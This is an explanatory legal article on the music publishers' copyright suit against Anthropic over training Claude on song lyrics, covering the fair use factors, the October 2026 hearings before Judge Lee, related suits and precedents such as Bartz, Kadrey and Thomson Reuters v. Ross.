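# Anthropic's fair use defense for training Claude on song lyrics

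## The lawsuit and the fair use test

In the copyright lawsuit *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, three music publishing groups, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, say the AI company Anthropic copied their song lyrics without permission or payment to build its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic replies that the copying was fair use. This defense, in section 107 of the US Copyright Act, permits some unlicensed copying, and courts weigh four factors to decide whether it applies. Judge Eumi Lee of the federal district court in San Jose, California, must decide whether it covers training a language model on millions of lyrics. She heard both sides on October 21, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), and held a second hearing on October 30. She had not ruled by early December.

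Reuters' *Anthropic seeks pivotal court win in music publisher lawsuit over AI training* (2026) described fair use as the key question in dozens of copyright cases that creators have brought against tech companies, including this one. A ruling from Lee would not bind other judges, and two judges in the same district have already ruled for AI developers on training with books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), from the AI copyright filings tracker PayAuthors, summarizes how the publishers distinguish their case. They argue that the book authors showed no infringing output, while Claude has reproduced the publishers' lyrics on request.

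Many people and groups who are not parties to the case have asked to file amicus briefs to inform the court. Trade groups for record labels, songwriters, book publishers and news publishers support the music publishers, as does the Authors Guild. Copyright law professors, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several tech industry groups support Anthropic. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, whose author took part in a brief for Anthropic, keeps a list of the proposed briefs.

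### The parties and the songs

A music publisher manages the rights to a song's words and melody, while a record label usually owns the recording. The publisher signs songwriters, licenses their work, and collects and passes on the royalties. Eight publishers, most of them from the Universal group, are plaintiffs here. Together they own or control rights in millions of compositions, but the suit concerns only 499, called the Works in Suit, which include songs by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys. The 499 figure comes from the publishers' 2026 motion; Lee's 2025 orders give 500.

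A judgment would settle liability only for the 499 songs in the suit, but Lee's reasoning would apply equally to the other lyrics in the training data. Anthropic says the lyrics came in as a tiny fraction of publicly available web text, and nobody suggests that it treated these 499 differently from the rest.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers accuse Anthropic of copying their lyrics to train its models. They say Claude then gave lyrics back to users, sometimes when users had asked for the words of a song and sometimes when they had asked for something else. The publishers also object to "new" lyrics that Claude wrote based on theirs. Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute and display a work, and to license derivative works, which are new works based on an existing one, such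 as a translation or remix. According to the publishers, training infringed the reproduction right, and Claude's output infringed all of these rights.

The two sides hardly disagree on the facts of the training. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, but disputes that the law requires a license for this. The two sides disagree more about the output. Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude does the copying, and that many of the outputs in evidence came from prompts by the publishers' own agents.

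The publishers also bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts the removal of copyright management information such as a song's title, author and owner. They say Anthropic stripped this information from lyrics while preparing its training data and then distributed the lyrics without it. Anthropic responds that the publishers haven't shown that it removed any. It has also pointed Judge Lee to *Doe v. GitHub*, in which the federal appeals court for the western states affirmed the dismissal of a similar claim over an AI coding model (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026).

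### How the case got here

The publishers sued in a federal court in Tennessee in October 2023. The case moved to the Northern District of California in June 2024, according to Justia's docket for *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*.

The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have restrained Anthropic while the case was running. In January 2025 Lee approved an agreement that resolved the part of the request about Claude's output. Anthropic agreed to maintain its guardrails, the measures it uses to stop Claude from producing copyrighted lyrics. In March 2025 Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics. The law firm Loeb & Loeb explains why in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. The order could have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including ones the publishers had yet to acquire, and Anthropic would have had no clear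 way of knowing which texts to avoid. Lee also found no irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not make good later, and thought the publishers' claims about the emerging market for training licenses were speculative. She did not rule on infringement or fair use, so the refusal is weak evidence of how she will decide either question now.

A day later she dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, but she let them amend those claims. Such claims come in two forms. Contributory infringement means knowing about someone else's infringement and materially helping it or inducing it. Vicarious infringement means profiting from someone else's infringement while declining to use one's power to stop it. The publishers had not identified any real user who obtained their lyrics, and they appeared to concede that some of their examples came from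 their own investigators.

The publishers filed an amended complaint in April 2025, and this time it survived Anthropic's motion to dismiss. They alleged that Anthropic had built guardrails after catching Claude reproducing lyrics, and that it received a notice each time a prompt triggered one. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), dated October 6, Judge Lee reasoned that if these allegations were true, Anthropic plausibly knew of specific infringements. Anthropic said they were untrue, but a judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual account at that stage, and Lee noted that she might revisit the facts later.

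The publishers sought to dismiss both of those claims permanently in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its brief, according to Anthropic. The dispute is now about Anthropic's own conduct.

Lee is considering motions from both sides. The publishers filed theirs on March 23, 2026, and Anthropic filed its own, combined with its opposition to theirs, on April 20. Four days later, Lee postponed most deadlines by about 90 days so she could coordinate the case with two newer lyrics suits against Anthropic that were also before her. Her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gave the publishers until August 17 to respond and Anthropic until September 8 to reply, and moved the hearing from July to October 21.

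### Summary judgment and the burden of proof

Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can make when no important fact is in dispute. The judge considers each motion separately, reading the evidence in favor of the party that opposes it. Lee could grant one of the motions in full or in part, or deny both and leave the disputed facts to a jury.

The publishers seek partial summary judgment. They want Lee to hold that Anthropic directly infringed the 499 works and that fair use does not excuse the copying. To prove infringement, they must show that they hold valid copyrights and that Anthropic copied the songs. A ruling for them would leave the amount of damages undecided. Anthropic wants a ruling that training was fair use, as well as judgment on the outputs, the DMCA claim and the claims that the publishers tried to withdraw.

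The fair use analysis depends heavily on whether training and outputs count as one use or two. Anthropic argued in its September reply that Lee must assess training separately from outputs. The publishers say the two are linked because Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics precisely so that it could respond to requests for them. Under Anthropic's view, a reproduced lyric is a separate possible infringement with its own legal analysis, while under the publishers' view it is evidence of the training's purpose.

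Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the defendant has to prove that copying that would otherwise infringe was justified. The Supreme Court made this point in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of a Roy Orbison song, and added that a defendant would have difficulty succeeding without favorable evidence about the relevant markets. The burden matters most where there is little evidence. Anthropic says the publishers lack evidence of market harm, but a lack of evidence does not automatically help Anthropic, because it has to prove its defense. Anthropic has also pleaded many other defenses, which the publishers call meritless. Those defenses play little part in these motions, and Anthropic itself has described fair use as the "core issue" in the case.

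A judge can decide fair use, even though it depends heavily on facts, because the Supreme Court treated it as a mixed question of law and fact in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). A jury may have to find the underlying facts, such as how a use affected sales, but whether those facts amount to fair use is a legal question for the judge.

### The four factors

Section 107 lists four factors that a court must consider:

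1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Under this factor courts ask whether a use is transformative, which means that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Creative works such as songs get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, in proportion to the whole, and how important that part was.
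4. The effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value. Potential markets count as well as existing ones.

Courts weigh the factors together in light of the purposes of copyright, so a use can be fair even if one or two factors go against it. The parties usually argue most about the first and fourth factors. These two also affect each other, because a copy that serves the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it in the market.

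The publishers say all four fair use factors weigh against Anthropic. They argue that its use is highly commercial and not transformative, that song lyrics are at the core of what copyright protects, and that Anthropic used all or nearly all of each work. On the fourth factor, they allege three injuries. The first is market substitution, in which people get lyrics from Claude instead of a licensed site. The second is market dilution, in which many new works that copy nothing compete with the originals and reduce what they earn. The third is harm to the market for training licenses, which are paid permissions to train AI models on works, because Anthropic used the lyrics for free.

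Anthropic's defense depends on the claim that training is transformative. It also argues that the publishers cannot count lost training licenses as market harm and have no evidence of any other market harm.

### How training copies text

A language model is a very large collection of numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. Before training, its predictions are useless. To train it, the developer runs a passage through the model, compares its prediction at each point with the word or word fragment that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that continuation more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent text on subjects that no single passage covered. It may also be able to repeat some passages almost word for word, which is called regurgitation. The risk is greater for text that appears many times in the training data,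 such as the lyrics of a famous song, which are repeated across the web. The publishers allege that at least some of Anthropic's co-founders knew of this tendency.

Training requires copies of the text, which Anthropic makes well before any user types a prompt. The publishers say it took lyrics from large datasets such as Common Crawl and The Pile, which contain text scraped from websites. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz* describes the next steps for books. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary, Anthropic first made a "cleaned" copy, without repeated matter such as headers and page numbers. It then converted this into a "tokenized" copy, in which short sequences of characters become numbers, and copied that version repeatedly during training. Alsup also assumed, for the purposes of that motion, that each finished model retained "compressed" copies of the books.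 Lyrics also have to be converted into tokens before a model can train on them. Anthropic would need a license or a defense for these copies even if Claude never repeated a line of any song.

### The other suits

The motions will not settle whether Anthropic pirated lyrics, though the publishers tried to raise that question in this case. They say they learned from the *Bartz* rulings in July 2025 that Anthropic had used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download books from pirate libraries, and the next month they asked to add claims about it. Lee denied the request in October 2025, as PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026) reports. So in January 2026 the publishers filed a second suit against Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and its co-founder Benjamin Mann, seeking more than $3 billion.

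PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026) summarizes that complaint, which lists 714 works that Anthropic allegedly obtained by torrenting collections of lyrics and sheet music. Another list, of 20,517 works, supports claims about training and output like those in the first suit. Anthropic asked Lee to pause the second suit indefinitely. She declined because it contained theories of infringement that the first did not, but she encouraged the parties to consider litigating a sample of the works first.

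On November 4, 2026 she dismissed claims in the second suit, with permission to amend. The motions before her covered much less than the whole case, though Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* describes the result broadly enough to suggest that all of it had been dismissed. Anthropic had moved to dismiss the copyright-information claim and the claim that Claude's outputs infringe, arguing on the latter that the complaint gave no example of an output reproducing any of the 20,517 works. Amodei had moved to dismiss the count of direct infringement by torrenting only as it applied to him, because the publishers described no copying he had done himself. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) describes what the motions challenged.

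Law360 reports a win for both Anthropic and Amodei, so Lee presumably dismissed the direct count against Amodei and one or both of the claims Anthropic had challenged. Neither motion challenged the torrenting count against Anthropic or the contributory claim against Amodei. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that Anthropic also did not ask Lee to dismiss the claim that it copied the works to train Claude. A fair use ruling in the first suit would therefore bear directly on this training claim, which covers about forty times as many songs.

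BMG, another music company, filed the third lyrics suit before Lee in March 2026, over 493 compositions. Some of them overlap with the works in the other two suits, and Anthropic has suggested that the plaintiffs may dispute who owns them. In April Lee asked the parties whether she could rule on summary judgment before anyone resolved such disputes. BMG's case is at an earlier stage. Anthropic moved in October to dismiss parts of it, including the claim over output from newer Claude models, and PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) gives a hearing date of February 24, 2027.

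In June 2024 the major record labels sued Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs, over the use of recordings. Those cases also depend on whether training is fair use. Music Business Worldwide reported that by August 2026 Universal and Warner had settled with Udio and signed licenses, and Warner had settled with Suno. Sony was still suing both services, and Universal was still suing Suno.

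## The October 2026 hearings before Judge Lee

Judge Lee heard the motions in an all-day hearing on October 21, 2026. Sonal Mehta argued for Anthropic and Matthew Oppenheim for the publishers. The lawyers returned on October 30, and by then she was losing patience with their answers.

### The arguments on October 21

Mehta told Lee that training Claude on lyrics was transformative and led to new content, EconoTimes reports. She also said the publishers had identified no specific market harm involving Claude or any other large language model.

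The reference to other models is important because the Supreme Court in *Campbell* told courts applying the fourth factor to ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. The publishers rely on this test in their August brief, arguing that harm need only be likely if the use spread, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). So even if they could show no harm from Claude alone, they could still point to harm from similar models that other companies trained the same way. Mehta argued that they had no evidence of that either.

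Oppenheim argued that AI-generated material could crowd the market, and said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. His argument was partly a forecast of future harm, which the fourth fair use factor allows for, but Lee would still need some reason to think the harm was likely.

The briefs go further than the lawyers' reported remarks. The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) describes a March filing in which the publishers say AI-generated songs are flooding streaming platforms and even topping the Billboard charts. Anthropic argues that lyrics help teach Claude human language, which it then uses in science, business and education. It says letting copyright owners block this technology would disregard the Supreme Court's view that copyright exists to benefit the public, not authors. That principle alone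 doesn't settle much, because US copyright serves the public partly by giving authors a financial reason to write.

### Lee's questions

Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supports their claim that it threatens demand for their works. For a lyric from Claude to reduce that demand, someone has to ask for it, set it to music and release the song, and then listeners, or companies looking for a song to license, have to choose it over one the publishers own. A count of requests for lyrics is evidence only of the first step.

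In March 2025 Lee had said the publishers were asking her to define a licensing market while fair use remained unsettled. That remark was about training licenses and is weak evidence of how she views competition from new lyrics.

Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee "appeared open" to Anthropic's defense, which is a reporter's impression of a long hearing. She said more specifically that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use.

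In music, a mash-up combines parts of existing songs. If Lee meant the word in that sense, she was talking about whether output containing pieces of protected lyrics could be fair use. Whether Anthropic could copy the lyrics for training is a separate question, and a court could answer the two differently. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court gave parodists room to borrow because a parody has to use some of a song to comment on it. A mash-up that made no comment on its sources would need some other justification.

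Lee also wondered how to "slice and dice" the case. She can grant either motion in part. Judge Alsup similarly divided *Bartz*, holding that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies in a central library was not.

The most obvious division is between training and output, which is the one Anthropic wants. Lee could then probably consider training for all 499 songs together, since neither side distinguishes among them on that issue. Output is harder to consider in bulk because Claude might have reproduced one song in full, adapted a second and never produced anything resembling a third.

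### The hearing on October 30

Lee's April order had also scheduled motions about expert witnesses for October 21, and the second hearing may have been for those. In these *Daubert* motions, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, one side asks the judge to exclude an expert whose methods it considers unreliable. Such a motion can affect a fair use ruling because parties often use economists to prove or dispute market harm. A side whose economist was excluded might have little left to offer on the fourth factor.

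Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" that day and said she had an "overarching concern" that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of AI output at issue.

Judge Lee's criticism sounds very different from what she said at the hearing nine days earlier, but she may not have changed her mind. She could find the defense plausible and still be annoyed that she can't tell how far it extends. Her criticism also doesn't mean she accepts the publishers' account of the market or of Anthropic's purpose.

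Anthropic's position is unclear about what role Claude's outputs should play. Mehta relied on them when she said that training leads to new content, yet Anthropic insists in its September reply brief that Lee judge training separately from outputs. Anthropic could reconcile these by saying that the purpose of training is a general ability to write, which no single output defines. Lee would then need to know which outputs count as evidence of that purpose and which ones Anthropic wants her to set aside. She may have meant something else by "slippery", but a ruling for Anthropic would have to address this point.

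### Why the categories of output matter

The publishers say Anthropic copied whole lyrics so that Claude could produce verbatim copies, AI derivatives and machine-made substitutes. The law treats these three kinds of text differently. A user who asks Claude for the words of a famous song and gets them has received a verbatim copy. A derivative might be the same song rewritten as a country ballad that keeps the story and many of the lines. A substitute might be a new song about divorce, written at a user's request, that copies no existing lyric.

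The full lyrics are the simplest case for the publishers, who can argue that Claude reproduced a protected work and that the user no longer needed a licensed lyrics site. The rewritten song is a harder case because a court would have to compare it with the original and decide whether it took enough protected expression to infringe. An output that shared only a theme or a general style would not infringe, since copyright doesn't protect those. If the rewrite took too much, Anthropic could still argue that this output was fair use, and Lee's comment about mash-ups seems most relevant here.

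The divorce song does not infringe any copyright if it copies nothing. The publishers can then use it only as evidence of market dilution, to show that training on their lyrics helped create a competitor. A total for "lyric outputs" would therefore be of limited use to Lee, because it would mix original songs with verbatim copies. An infringement ruling could not cover the original songs, however many Claude wrote, and finding those songs harmless would not resolve the dispute over the verbatim copies.

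The categories also affect who is responsible. Direct infringement requires volitional conduct, which roughly means that the defendant itself caused the copying. Anthropic says users cause any lyric output by asking for it. According to PayAuthors, the publishers reply that the guardrails show Anthropic controls what Claude produces. Anthropic says it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them, and it cites them as evidence that it tries to prevent copying.

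This dispute over who makes the copy matters for verbatim copies and derivatives, but not for original songs, which don't infringe. It matters more now that the publishers have sought to drop their claims that Anthropic is liable for infringement by users. If Lee decides that the user makes the copy, the publishers may be unable to hold Anthropic liable for those outputs in this suit. They could still argue that the outputs are evidence of why Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics.

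That argument depends on how Lee defines the use she is judging. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a case about Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court focused on the specific use that the copyright owner had challenged, and said the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic cites the case for treating the training of a general-purpose model as a use of its own. On this view, lyrics are a small part of Claude's training data and output. The publishers define the use as copying lyrics so that Claude can supply lyrics, and say its work on coding or drug research is unrelated. Each side is therefore asking Lee to consider different outputs, and she must choose one set or find a reason to consider both before she can weigh purpose or market harm.

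Unclear categories also make summary judgment harder to grant. If the parties disagree about whether particular outputs copy a song or merely resemble it, Lee may have to leave that question to a jury. She could still rule on training first if she decided that the ruling didn't depend on the answer. Under the publishers' theory, the ruling partly does depend on it, because they use the outputs as evidence of what the training was for.

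### After the hearings

Lee had not ruled on the motions by early December. Her November 4 order in the second suit, which Law360 reported, did not decide whether training on lyrics is fair use.

Judge Lee may be under little pressure to rule quickly. When she rearranged the schedule in April, she said she would revisit the dates for the pretrial conference and trial later. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026) called it unclear then whether any court would rule in 2026 on summary judgment about whether AI training is fair use, but named Lee's case as one that might produce a decision.

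## The court rulings both sides rely on

Judge Lee has to follow the decisions of the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Supreme Court has never ruled on AI training, so the two precedents that matter most here are about a rap song and a magazine cover. Decisions by other appeals courts and trial judges, including the existing rulings on AI training, may persuade her, but she is free to disagree with them.

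### Campbell and transformative use

*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, like the case before Lee, was a music publisher's suit over lyrics. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked Acuff-Rose for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Acuff-Rose refused, but the group released its version anyway. The parody copied the original's opening line and bass riff but replaced most of the romantic lyrics with crude ones. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher, partly because it presumed that commercial copying was unfair.

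In 1994 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this presumption. It told courts to ask whether a new work merely takes the place of the original or is transformative, a term it borrowed from a 1990 article by Judge Pierre Leval. The more transformative the work, the less it matters that the copier made money. Lunney (2025), a critic of the decision, traces the role of transformative use in fair use law to this case.

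A fair use claim is weaker when someone borrows from a work without commenting on it, only to get attention or to avoid the effort of creating something fresh. The commercial nature of the use then counts for more.

The Court also explained that market harm means sales lost when people take the copy in place of the original. A parody might also reduce a song's sales by mocking it, as a scathing review might, but copyright doesn't protect an owner from criticism. The Court left open whether the parody was fair and sent the case back for evidence on whether the group had hurt the market for rap versions that weren't parodies, and whether it had taken too much of the music.

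Lee can take her general test from *Campbell*, but its facts are very different from those in her case. 2 Live Crew made one new song from an existing one, and listeners could hear what the group had borrowed and what it had added. Anthropic made internal copies of a huge number of texts and did not intend anyone outside the company to read the copies.

### Warhol and the specific use

For years after *Campbell*, some courts treated almost any new meaning or message as enough to make a use transformative. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

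Lynn Goldsmith photographed Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use one of the photographs as a reference for a single illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made 15 other works from the same photograph without her permission. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue. Goldsmith received nothing. The Court ruled for her 7–2.

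*Warhol* analyzes the first fair use factor in three steps. A court first identifies the specific use that the copyright owner challenges, which in that case was the foundation's licensing of *Orange Prince* to Condé Nast in 2016. The majority gave no opinion on whether Warhol's creation of the pictures was fair use.

The court then compares the purpose of that use with that of the original. Goldsmith's photograph and *Orange Prince* were both portraits that magazines could use to illustrate stories about Prince. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the image a new meaning by turning a vulnerable person into an icon. The majority replied that new meaning is relevant but not enough by itself. A film adaptation also adds meaning to a novel, but the novelist still has the right to license it.

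Finally, the court weighs how much the purposes differ against how commercial the use is. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, if the two purposes are the same or very similar and the use is commercial, the first factor will often weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other strong justification. The foundation had no such justification.

The majority contrasted this with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. The label exists to sell soup, while the paintings comment on consumer culture, and nobody buys one as a substitute for the other.

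*Warhol* covers only the first factor, because the foundation had not asked the Court to review the rest, but it changed how judges begin the analysis. In his *Order on Fair Use* in *Bartz*, Judge Alsup read it to mean that a judge should look at what the copier actually did with a work, not what it intended. He added that a judge should define each use narrowly enough that a fair use doesn't also excuse a separate infringing one. His example was Google's book-scanning project, in which Google and its partner libraries used the scans to tell people about books, provide copies for readers with print disabilities, and keep backups in case the originals were lost. Lee must also define each use of the lyrics before analyzing it, and the Supreme Court gave no formula for doing so.

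### Bartz v. Anthropic

By October 2025, three federal trial judges had decided whether copying for AI training was fair use. *The Fair Use Triangle* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) counts two rulings for the developer and one against. The two for developers, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, came in the same week of June 2025.

In early 2021 Anthropic's co-founder Benjamin Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, and Anthropic later took at least seven million more copies from two pirate libraries. In 2024 it began buying print books, often secondhand, cutting off their bindings and scanning them. It kept all the copies in a central library, which it planned to store forever, and trained different models on different parts of it. Three authors sued Anthropic over this copying.

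Alsup held that training was fair use but that keeping the pirated library was not. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair, because Anthropic destroyed each paper copy and kept one digital copy in its place. Anthropic argued that the pirated library was part of training, but it had kept books even after deciding never to train on them.

Alsup found the purpose of training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the models to people who read in order to learn to write. The authors objected that the models had memorized their creative expression. Alsup assumed that the models had retained copies of the books, but this didn't change his conclusion because Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the user, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy.

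He also accepted that Anthropic valued these books for their good writing. He wrote that it could have trained without them, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and computing. So in his view, a developer's use of a work could be transformative even if the developer wanted the work for its expression and had alternatives.

The authors also relied on *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the one ruling that had gone against a developer. Alsup answered that Ross had trained a tool for finding court opinions to compete with another such tool, whereas Claude writes new text. He thought *White v. West Publishing* was closer, because a New York judge had found fair use there on facts that Alsup described as much like training an AI on legal documents to produce new legal writing. The comparison is loose, because the legal databases in *White* had copied a lawyer's briefs for subscribers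 to search and read, and did not generate new ones.

Anthropic had resisted showing which books it used for which models. Alsup held the gaps in the record against Anthropic because it had asked for summary judgment on its own defense. Lee complained in October 2026 that she couldn't get clear answers about output, which raises a similar problem.

Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion in September 2025, according to slides by the law professor Contreras (2026). Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's holding on training.

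### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and used them to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, but LexisNexis reports that he warned it would not qualify as fair use "in many circumstances" because AI could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had dismissed that concern, likening it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

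Chhabria ruled for Meta because of the evidence, though he thought its conduct might well be unlawful. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and it offered expert analysis that found no effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors had barely argued that AI-written books would compete with theirs, and had offered almost no evidence of it. Chhabria wrote that they had made the wrong arguments and that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general. The suit was not a class action, so the ruling affected only the thirteen authors who sued.

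*Kadrey* is an awkward precedent for both sides because a judge who followed its reasoning could rule for either one, depending on whether the music publishers had brought better evidence of market harm than the plaintiffs in that case did.

Chhabria and Alsup also defined the use differently. Alsup treated the pirated library as separate from training. Chhabria judged Meta's downloading by the training it was meant to serve, so the training's transformative purpose helped to excuse the downloading too. The authors also claimed that Meta had distributed their books through torrenting, in which users upload parts of files while they download. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains that this claim remained open because neither side had asked for summary judgment on it.

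Neither judge had evidence of infringing output. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books but could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. Alsup wrote that if Claude's users had seen infringing output, the authors "would have a different case". He did not say whether such output would make the training itself less likely to be fair use or only give the authors another claim. The music publishers have put verbatim lyrics from Claude into the record, so Lee must answer a question that neither judge had to consider.

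Lawyers disagreed somewhat about how much the two rulings established. Crowell & Moring, in *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* (2025), found no settled consensus and expected that appeals courts or legislators would have to provide one. Morrison Foerster (February 2026) saw judges moving toward agreement that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, though sharply divided on other issues. The two rulings were still a small sample, issued by two judges in one district in the same week on similar facts.

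### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, which lawyers use to search for court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarizes. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from opinions.

To train its system, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, each labeled as a great, good, topical or irrelevant answer. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answers were usually the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable data and used them to teach its system which passages answer which questions, but it never showed the headnotes to users.

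In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely denied summary judgment in 2023, leaving fair use for a jury. He changed his mind in February 2025, and Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* calls his new decision the first US ruling on whether using works as AI training data is fair. Bibas held that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not transformative, because Ross took them to build a competitor. He also found harm to a potential market for AI training data, which the law professor Matthew Sag disputed in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025).

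Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The court affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026. This was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use and AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

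Ross's best argument was that it had used the headnotes only as an intermediate step. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross fed them into a training process and gave its users only public court opinions. The panel thought this was arguably a slight difference, but it looked at what the training was for, and both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the panel therefore considered the use "minimally transformative, at best".

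Ross also cited cases in which courts had allowed software companies to copy code as an intermediate step. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied the code of Sega's games to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit found this fair because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional elements that copyright doesn't protect. Ross, however, could have written its questions from some ten million court opinions that nobody owns. It used headnotes because they were quicker, and the Third Circuit responded that "ease is not a justification for copying".

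This is in tension with *Bartz*, where Alsup knew that Anthropic could have trained without the authors' books at greater expense, but the two rulings can be reconciled. The Third Circuit had already found that Ross and Westlaw shared a purpose, so Ross needed a further justification for its copying. Alsup had found that Anthropic's purpose was very different from the authors', so Anthropic didn't need one. A judge therefore has to decide what a model is for before deciding how much weight to give the alternatives.

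The remaining factors also mostly went against Ross. The second slightly favored Ross because headnotes are largely factual. On the third, Ross had copied far less than 1 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the panel treated each headnote as a complete work and found that Ross had taken more than it needed. Bibas had decided that factor for Ross because Ross never showed the headnotes to the public. The fourth went against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw and had advertised it as one, and some law firms had switched.

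In April, the same court, the Third Circuit, had held in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defense, even though its copying was commercial and word for word. The case didn't involve AI training. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes, and it had copied technical standards that the standards organization ASTM wrote and local governments then adopted into law. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, UpCodes published the standards to tell people what the law is, and ASTM hadn't proved that this took away its customers. Ross relied heavily on the decision, but its lawyer conceded in June, under questioning from the judges, that to a user the two products were, at some level, the same.

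### How far Ross reaches

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gave the view of the Third Circuit's decision held by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The group also thought the court had misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright can't protect a way of expressing an idea when there are very few other ways to express it.

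The panel stressed that Ross's system was not generative. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that headnotes are also less creative than most of the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that Ross competed more directly with the owner. Anthropic's use looks less like Ross's because Claude writes new text and Anthropic doesn't publish songs. But a lyric is far more creative than a headnote, so the factor that slightly favored Ross should favor the music publishers.

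The decision's method is the part most likely to matter elsewhere, since a judge in any AI case could look past the training step to the finished product. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning almost immediately. The method was quick to apply to Ross because its product did one thing. Claude writes code, answers medical questions and drafts letters as well as lyrics, and the Third Circuit didn't have to say how to find the purpose of a product with so many uses.

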